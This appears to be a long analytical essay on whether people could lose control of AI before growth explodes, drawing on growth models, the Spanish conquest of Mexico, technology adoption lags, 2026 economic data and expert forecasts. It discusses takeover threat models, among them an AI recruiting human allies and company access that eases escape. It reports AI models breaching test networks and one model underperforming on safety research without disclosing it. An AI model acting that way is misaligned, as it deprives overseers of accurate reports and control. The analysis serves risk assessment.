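The production estimates leave several years between capable AI and explosive growth, during which people could lose control. Nobody has lived through such a period, so researchers have used history to extrapolate world output, to find a case in which power changed hands before growth sped up, and to judge how long new technology takes to affect the economy.

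### A curve that reaches infinity

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, formalizes the loop between people and ideas described earlier. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and population is always as large as technology can support, population's growth rate is proportional to its size. In Kremer's figures, the annual growth rate rises from 0.0003% a million years ago to 2% in the 1960s.

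A curve like this reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. They were evidently joking, according to David Roodman, who tells the story in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. Kremer's fuller model allows for such a slowdown once incomes are high enough.

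Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), fits a similar curve to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it is

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is world output, *s* sets the overall pace and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. This is the earlier equation for self-improving technology with *r* = 1 + *B*, so output reaches infinity in a finite time if *B* is above 0. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by 46% and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. At that ratio the next doubling would take 13 years and the one after that nine, and output would become infinite around 2060.

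With random shocks included, Roodman's median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. This is earlier than 2060 because growth has recently been slower than the fitted curve implies for an economy of this size, and the model assumes that the usual relationship between size and growth will return. The fit looks impressive, with most of the historical data falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. The Industrial Revolution appears on Roodman's graph as only a small fluctuation.

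The model's errors are systematic, though. When Roodman fits it only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above its predictions, and output since 1990 has been well below them. On a smooth curve that reached infinity in 2047, the world economy would grow by about 9% in 2026, three times the actual rate. With data only up to 2000, the median date for reaching infinity was 2031, so adding 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later.

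The ancient data are a bigger problem than the recent fit. Kremer and Roodman both take most of their early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) shows that many of the atlas's numbers are little more than guesses. The atlas gives 35% of countries the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected.

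Anyone who fits a curve to such figures risks rediscovering the assumptions behind them. Kremer partly answers this by arguing that filling gaps with steady exponential growth would count against his theory, which needs growth to accelerate. His argument doesn't address ordinary errors in the figures. Roodman tested the effect of such errors by shrinking or inflating the old figures, the earliest by a factor of almost three, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But he shifted all the old figures in the same direction, so his test can't show what would happen if some were too high and others too low.

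Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-time jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. In a detailed reply, a commenter accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argues that a theory of separate jumps needs more adjustable parameters and still fits the period after 1500 badly, because growth kept rising throughout. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls acceleration a reasonable but ambiguous fit. That seems right for the last five centuries but seems to overstate the fit for earlier periods.

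Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as explode. In one of his simulations, production wears down natural resources, and output surges and then falls to zero. That outcome depends on a damage rate he chose for illustration, so it isn't evidence that growth would end in disaster.

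The curve is a good reason not to assume that growth must stay at 3%, but it gives a poor estimate of when explosive growth would begin. It has no bearing on whether explosive growth or an existential catastrophe would come first, because it doesn't represent AI or human control.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo uses Roodman's series to argue that Europeans came to dominate much of the world before economic growth accelerated. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo argues that in the year 1000 it was unclear whose people and values would come to dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and people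 outside Europe could do little about it. He also points out that the European empires expanded while fighting one another, so rivalry among AI systems might not protect people.

One reader objected that growth in the leading countries had risen much earlier. Annual population growth, a rough guide to output growth before people's incomes rose much, looks like this:

| Period | Britain | Spain | World |
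|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

The world column is the least reliable, for the reasons Guinnane gives. Britain's growth had nearly tripled by the middle period, which supports the objection. But Spain's growth hardly changed, even though Spain conquered Mexico and Peru.

Productivity figures also give each side some support. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use wages and population to estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The conquests of Mexico and Peru therefore came more than half a century before English productivity began to rise. European control of the oceans in 1700 came after a century of rising productivity, though growth of 2% a decade would have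 been almost impossible to notice at the time.

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought his main point still held. He had picked 1700 because an observer could first have said around then that growth was changing, and by then the point of no return had passed. He also conceded that the case was weaker evidence of a gap between power and growth than he had thought.

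His critic translated the case into modern terms. US output would double in 15 years, growing about 5% a year, and then double again in seven, growing about 10% a year. A cautious observer would admit that something had changed only at the end of the second doubling. On that reading, anyone watching the right country could have seen signs earlier, and the observer required too much evidence.

Conquest may also have contributed to growth. Bouscasse and colleagues cite an argument by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson that Western Europe began to pull away from other regions around 1500, after Europeans reached the Americas and found the sea route to India. Bouscasse and colleagues also list expanding trade among the plausible causes of England's later growth. If that's right, power over distant places came first and helped cause the acceleration. An AI system or a small group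 that seized power early might likewise set off a growth explosion afterwards.

A more serious problem for Kokotajlo is that Europeans ruled few of the world's people by 1700. In the estimates Kremer uses, the Americas had about 14 million of the world's 420 million people in 1500, or 3%. Those estimates are at the low end for the Americas, but even four times as many people would have been only 12% of the total. In Africa and mainland Asia, where far more people lived, Europeans mostly held coastal bases. Britain's conquest of India began in earnest in 1757, and European powers divided up most of Africa only after 1880, well into the industrial age. No European power colonized Japan, which industrialized under its own government. So the Aztecs had passed the point of no return long before 1700, but it's doubtful that most of humanity had passed it by then.

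Disease and local allies contributed heavily to the fastest conquests. Smallpox killed many people in the Aztec capital before the final siege in 1521, and most of the soldiers who attacked the city came from rival Mexican peoples, not from Spain. The role of disease makes this a weaker precedent for AI, unless an AI system used a pathogen as a weapon. But the reliance on allies strengthens the comparison, because Cortés needed only enough of an advantage to lead people who already had their own reasons to fight. An AI system that could offer money, advice or military plans might find human allies in the same way.

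The Spanish advantage had not required fast growth. Rising seas cut the Americas off from the Old World at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE. On Kremer's theory, the Old World had more people and therefore more inventors, so its technology advanced slightly faster for over 11,000 years. He found that by 1500 the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The probability of four regions matching by chance is 1 in 24. A gap that had opened too slowly for anyone to notice became decisive as soon as ships connected the two sides. Power depends on how far ahead one side is, which growth figures don't measure.

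Unlike the Aztecs, AI developers would be facing something they built. They can test their systems, retrain them, limit what they can reach and switch them off, and they may notice a system gaining an advantage while that advantage is still small. But an AI system starts inside the companies and governments it would have to overcome, an advantage Cortés lacked. Which side's advantage matters more depends on how well the tests work, and we can't determine that from the conquest of Mexico.

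### Slow adoption and the productivity J-curve

Conquest could happen faster than growth partly because the technologies of the time spread slowly through the economy. Later inventions also spread slowly. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

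Much of the delay came from how people used the motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building, and machines had to stand close to the shafts. At first many owners replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The gains were larger once each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. These changes required new designs and people who understood them, and owners were reluctant to scrap old factories that still ran.

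Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, more than twenty years after the first microprocessors, and slowed again about a decade later.

Measured productivity can even fall at first when companies adopt a major new technology. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Companies spend a lot of time retraining people and reorganizing work. This is an investment that pays off later, but national accounts mostly leave it out. Statisticians count the hours spent on it but not what those hours produced.

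Imagine a company with 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For three years it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and from the fourth year everyone is back at work and output is 20% higher:

| Period | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1–3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Year 4 onward | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% and later rises by 26%, although the true gain is 20%. Productivity figures can therefore be disappointing even while AI is spreading quickly.

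The J-curve can't hide explosive growth, however. For true output to grow by 30% in a year while measured output grew by 3%, unmeasured investment would have to rise that year by 27% of the previous year's output. People would notice if companies moved that many workers and machines into reorganization. The effect can hide a few percentage points of growth, which could delay an early warning but wouldn't prevent people from recognizing explosive growth once it was under way.

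AI might not take decades to spread, because it can help install itself. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and suggest a better way to organize the work. It also runs on computers and networks that companies already have. Christiano has argued to Kokotajlo that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier ones did, so companies could deploy them and growth could speed up in the months or years before much better versions appear.

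How much time this saves depends on what caused the delay. Suppose a technology takes 40 years to transform factories: 20 for people to learn how to use it and 20 for old buildings and equipment to wear out. If AI makes the learning ten times faster, the total falls only to 22 years. In office work, where replacing equipment might take two years, the same speed-up would cut the total from 22 years to four. AI should therefore spread much faster than electricity did through work done on computers, with a smaller gain in speed in factories, farms and building sites until robots can rebuild them. Law and liability could slow adoption in any of these settings.

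Faster adoption wouldn't necessarily mean that growth came before loss of control. An AI system that can install itself in a company with little human help needs access to the company's systems and permission to change them. The same access and permission would also help a system trying to escape control. If companies grant them freely, both delays in Kokotajlo's comparison get shorter.

### How much one case can prove

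Kokotajlo chose the colonial example because it fits, but he warns against relying on it heavily and notes that other analogies may be just as good. Perhaps the internet corresponds to the sailing ships and AI to the steam engine, in which case power has already shifted to large technology companies. Electric motors and computers would be counterexamples, since both transformed the economy without anyone losing control to them, though neither could act on its own.

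The conquest of Mexico and Peru shows that power can shift before output accelerates, but not how often it does. If every frequency from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, a single randomly chosen example of power shifting first would leave a 90% range of about 22% to 97%. An example chosen in hindsight is even weaker evidence. For a better estimate, historians would still have to list the major technological advantages of the past without knowing how each turned out, then date the shift in power and the rise in output for every one.

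## Economic and AI data through 2026

AI progress and economic growth are now measured regularly, whereas economists have to guess at output in 1700. By December 2026, AI had produced proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but the US economy was growing no faster than it often had before. Whether this gap between AI progress and economic growth is evidence for an early loss of control depends partly on what the figures count.

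### Ordinary growth and a falling labor share

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. An annual rate shows how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose 1.1% during the quarter itself (IANS, 2026, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*).

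At 4.3% a year, output would take more than 16 years to double. The growth rate was also volatile in 2025, at 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of a new trend.

Productivity growth over a full year is a steadier measure. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from a weak 1.5% in the previous business cycle and close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

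Manufacturing has changed even less and shows no sign of an industrial explosion. Its productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, and its output has grown by only 0.1% a year since 2019.

Workers' share of income has changed more. Labor received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the bureau's series began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year, and Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) noted that pay was lagging productivity. By a broader measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all US income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) predicts that 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

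### Building data centers and using AI

The headline GDP growth rate includes both data center construction and productivity gains from using AI. Construction adds to GDP while it lasts, but a company that uses AI to produce more with the same staff can keep that gain every year afterwards. The feedback loops in growth theory depend on these productivity gains.

In the third quarter, business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8%, and all fixed investment, which includes construction, grew at 12%, according to 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*. But much of the hardware comes from abroad. If an American company spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes to foreign factories, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $30 million, because statisticians subtract imports. Imports of all kinds took about 2.6 percentage points off growth in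 the quarter.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending* (2026). The $330 billion increase equals about 1% of US GDP, so it could add up to a percentage point to US growth, before subtracting imports and projects in other countries.

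Growth depends on the increase in spending, though, not its level. If the four companies spent $740 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing to growth, even though they would be building just as fast.

AI use is harder to find in the economic data. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That is about 0.3% of US GDP, and many of the customers are outside the US.

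Not all of this revenue adds to GDP. When a law firm buys $1 million of AI services, statisticians subtract the purchase from the law firm's output to avoid counting it twice. GDP rises only if the firm produces more. If it does the same work with fewer people, GDP stays the same until the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Such gains should eventually show up in productivity growth. If AI use explained the entire rise from 1.5% to 2.3% a year, it would have added 0.8 percentage points, which is valuable but a tiny part of the increase needed to reach 30%. AI's actual contribution is probably smaller, because the period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared and because software and data centers themselves count as output.

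### What AI can do

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson describes it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November, also with AI's help. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

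In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's results for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

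The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among when it predicts the next piece of text. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is, the old pace cut perplexity by about 2% a year and the new pace cuts it by 14% a year.

The sevenfold speedup in this measure does not show that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. AI became far more useful in that time, mostly through later stages of training that the measure leaves out. The measure's slow starting pace therefore makes the acceleration look larger.

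The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the timing to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then solving the problem and applying the research accumulated over that period all at once. METR's two trend lines together give a total fall of about 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026, or 0.047 a year. If gw is right, that average may be closer to the underlying pace than either line is. Another full year at 0.156 would be hard to explain as catching up.

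Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited. Two broader indexes of AI ability show no similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled since October 2025 is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up. METR thinks AI probably caused much of the gain but found no decisive evidence of this, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026).

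The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, ongoing), doubts that AI caused Anthropic's progress to double in speed. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were too weak then to explain it. Anthropic's doubling might come from the same improvement in training, made a year later.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies in effect that any explanation of the speed-up supports some part of the self-improvement loop. If AI labor didn't cause it, research must be yielding more progress than people thought. That is a fair point about the past year, but if the progress came from a single successful training method, the next one may not be as good. Davidson thinks the study is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that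 progress would then keep accelerating. Davidson also thinks that extra AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still come later.

Tests of hacking ability are more directly relevant to loss of control. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had defeated the institute's hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately included a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against it every time.

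The conditions favored the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so an attacker could afford many attempts. Separately, OpenAI reported in November that one of its models had done worse on some safety research and had not disclosed this.

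AI looks much less capable in everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. An extrapolation from benchmarks implies that in September 2026 the best AI could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the task length implied by OpenAI's internal data and 177 times that implied by Google's. Those ratios put the task length at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

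Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies. Still, a large gap between AI's performance on tests and on messy work would help explain why such capable AI has had so little effect on productivity. The gap also counts against an early takeover, which would be messy work that people would try to stop.

### Why GDP misses some of AI's effects

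Part of the gap between AI's abilities and economic output may come from how statisticians measure output. *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion article in Gulf Times, argues that the most powerful technologies disappear fastest from measured GDP because their prices fall so far. In its example, a drug that gave everyone a hundred years of perfect health would add almost nothing to world GDP if automated factories made it for close to zero cost.

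The effect of such a price fall on measured growth depends on how statisticians adjust for it. Suppose companies spend the same amount on software two years in a row, and the second year's software does 20% more. Real software investment rises by 20% if statisticians treat the improvement as a price cut, but stays flat if they miss it. If software is 2% of GDP, the difference is 0.4 percentage points of GDP growth. This matters in practice because software accounted for much of the upward revision to third-quarter investment, and the change in software mainly reflected new price data.

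GDP can also miss the value of free services. If a free chatbot replaces a $100 consultation, the customer gets the advice and saves $100, but GDP falls until someone spends the money on something else. The economist Martin Feldstein noted in 2017 that smartphones had vastly improved communication while the telecommunications sector's share of GDP barely changed.

The Gulf Times article also predicts that much of the work done with AI will cancel out. If two opposing law firms both use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage and nobody else benefits. GDP correctly shows no gain in that case. But this kind of use is worrying for the question of control, because a technology that mainly helps one side beat another can shift power without raising output.

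AI that stays inside a laboratory is the hardest to detect in economic data. An unreleased model earns no revenue, and national accounts mostly value a company's own research at what it costs. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on research each year for two years and AI doubles the number of discoveries in the second, its measured research spending is still $10 billion. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that is already ahead of GPT-6.2. The unreleased superhuman system in Kokotajlo's example would affect GDP just as little.

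Like the productivity J-curve, these problems could hide several percentage points of growth but not an explosion in physical output. GDP is therefore a much better indicator of an industrial explosion than of an intelligence explosion.

### What each side can infer

The evidence from 2026 is consistent with the view that people will lose control of AI before growth speeds up. AI proves famous theorems and breaks into hardened networks, yet productivity grows at its long-run average. AI also gained research and hacking abilities early, while factories have barely changed, which makes an early loss of control more plausible if it requires mainly cognitive skills.

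Their opponents can point to the AI industry's large revenues and enormous investment, which have come before any known point of no return. This fits Christiano's expectation that weaker AI would be very profitable before any AI was powerful enough to take over. But AI companies are still a smaller part of the economy than in his example, in which they grow from 1% to 15% of it. A point of no return could also pass unnoticed, and AI profits might even help cause it.

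Neither ordinary growth nor large AI revenues should change anyone's mind very much. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary growth alongside AI this capable had an 80% chance under the early-loss view and a 50% chance under the growth-first view, since the latter also allows for weak links and slow adoption. Someone who started at even odds between the two views would move to 62% for early loss. If large revenues at this stage then had a 90% chance under the growth-first view and a 60% chance under the early-loss view, that person would fall back to about 52% for early loss.

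### Indicators that could give warning

Before the third-quarter figures came out, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated its twelve indicators, which cover the United States, as follows:

| Indicator | Rating | What a rise could warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity (three indicators) | Neutral | Explosive growth that has begun |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Neutral | Growth that investors expect |
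| Capital's share of income | Strong | Production without workers, and people's loss of bargaining power |
| Capital's share across the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest sector (two indicators) | Neutral | Machines that build machines |
| Computing and related equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | A build-up of AI hardware |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | A shift toward software |
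| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | A shift toward software and ideas |
| Energy consumption | Neutral | Physical expansion |
| Electricity generation | Mild | Data centers, then physical expansion |

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates the values that would be normal if the trend had stopped at its 2010 level. A one-year average above 95% of the simulated values counts as strong evidence, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence.

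An indicator can rate highly under this method just by continuing an old trend. Both "strong" indicators were already rising before modern AI, and the lab describes them as continuing that rise. They are consistent with a takeoff but don't show that AI has started one. Five of the twelve indicators rate mild or strong. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 would get those ratings on average, and five or more would about 7% of the time.

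Capital's share across the supply chain looks like the most useful early warning of an industrial explosion. It measures how much of each dollar spent on a product eventually goes to the owners of machines and other capital instead of to workers, counting every supplier. At 100%, machines would be making more machines with no human labor anywhere in the chain, the loop that Binder models. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling. Output growth would confirm an explosion only later, and electricity use might rise for years just because companies were building data centers.

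None of the twelve indicators could reliably show that people were losing control of AI. Capital's share of income comes closest, because a rise can mean that people are losing bargaining power. But it has been rising for decades for many reasons, and it wouldn't change if an AI system deceived its developers or stole access to computers. The lab's focus on direct economic effects makes sense for detecting growth but leaves out the evidence most relevant to control.

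That evidence comes from the laboratories and the people who test their models. Pachocki proposes that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Such a limit would take effect before an AI system did any harm, whereas GDP can respond only afterwards. In response, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and supports shared measures. But he warns that loss does not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

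Outsiders can see only part of this evidence. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling material from its study. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once two models defeat AISI's hardest network every time, that network can't show how much better the next model is.

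A point of no return depends partly on whether governments and companies can still change course. Better tests would not measure that, and no index tracks it. A practical check would be whether AI companies adopt limits like Pachocki's and stop when a profitable model reaches one.

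## Forecasts and market prices

Forecasters and investors have to predict the future from the evidence available now. Forecasters can consider evidence that statistics don't capture, and investors lose money if they weigh that evidence badly.

### What forecasters expect of growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the lowest is 0.07. The other two are 18 points, from a model in which AI takes over all work within twenty years, and 30 points, from GATE.

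Most of these estimates come from a single model each. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it.

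Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance coding jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

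An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios left open how widely people would use it.

On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13% and the public gave it 18%. The median forecasts of annual US growth were:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
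|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at most tasks, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, far below explosive growth. At that rate, output takes 25 years to grow 2.4-fold, compared with a little over three years at 30%. Economists saw only a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7% in this scenario, and AI experts saw the same chance that it would exceed 9.3%.

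The economists' reasons included weak links, slow adoption, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect modest growth before 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when affordable robots that can work in any factory would have existed for at least fifteen years. In Binder's simulations, energy output quadruples within seven years of full automation. The economists could still be right if governments restricted robots or people didn't want much more output, but either would have to hold growth down for a very long time.

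Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from it usually assumed slower progress in robotics. They also suggest that the historical growth figures on the survey page may have anchored respondents' answers.

Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they split up the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth under the same AI scenario accounted for 16% of the variation, while disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. But the rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI capability, so two economists who imagined very different AI systems would count as disagreeing about economics. Disagreement about AI capability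 therefore probably accounts for more than 0.3% of the variation.

### Whether forecasters' bias about AI extends to growth

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, whose six-month predictions usually took between six and 18 months to come true.

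Forecasts of AI progress can quickly go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey in which the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The same experts expected AI to reach eight hours around 2030. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, and by September the extrapolation from benchmarks that Naam examined had reached 26.7 hours.

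Some forecasters came closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On the fifth benchmark, a hacking test, AI beat the forecast by 20 percentage points.

Todd's results are a good reason to think that 14% was too low a probability for rapid progress, but a much weaker reason to raise growth forecasts. Even if the economists had been certain of rapid progress, their own growth forecast for 2025–29 would have risen only from 2.5% to 3.3%.

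Two other pieces of evidence support this. A separate expert panel in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress was more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but made almost the same economic forecasts. AI also advanced faster than predicted in 2026, yet US productivity grew at close to its long-run average, much as the economists had expected.

Forecasters may be biased about economics too. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that forecasters in 2025 underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Revenue is more closely related to economic growth than benchmark scores are, though it can double several times before it affects GDP much. The most important forecasts here are of growth after AI can do nearly everything, and they have no track record because no such economy has existed yet.

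### Forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
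| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a deadlier one happened.

A catastrophe of this size would not necessarily be existential. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts in a 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. However, the panel's question leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

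An earlier survey of AI researchers included that possibility, asking for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. The researchers disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, but thinks they were probably repeating what people had written.

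According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the institute's panel expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The same panel gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The fastest-growing tenth of futures could contain all of that risk or none of it.

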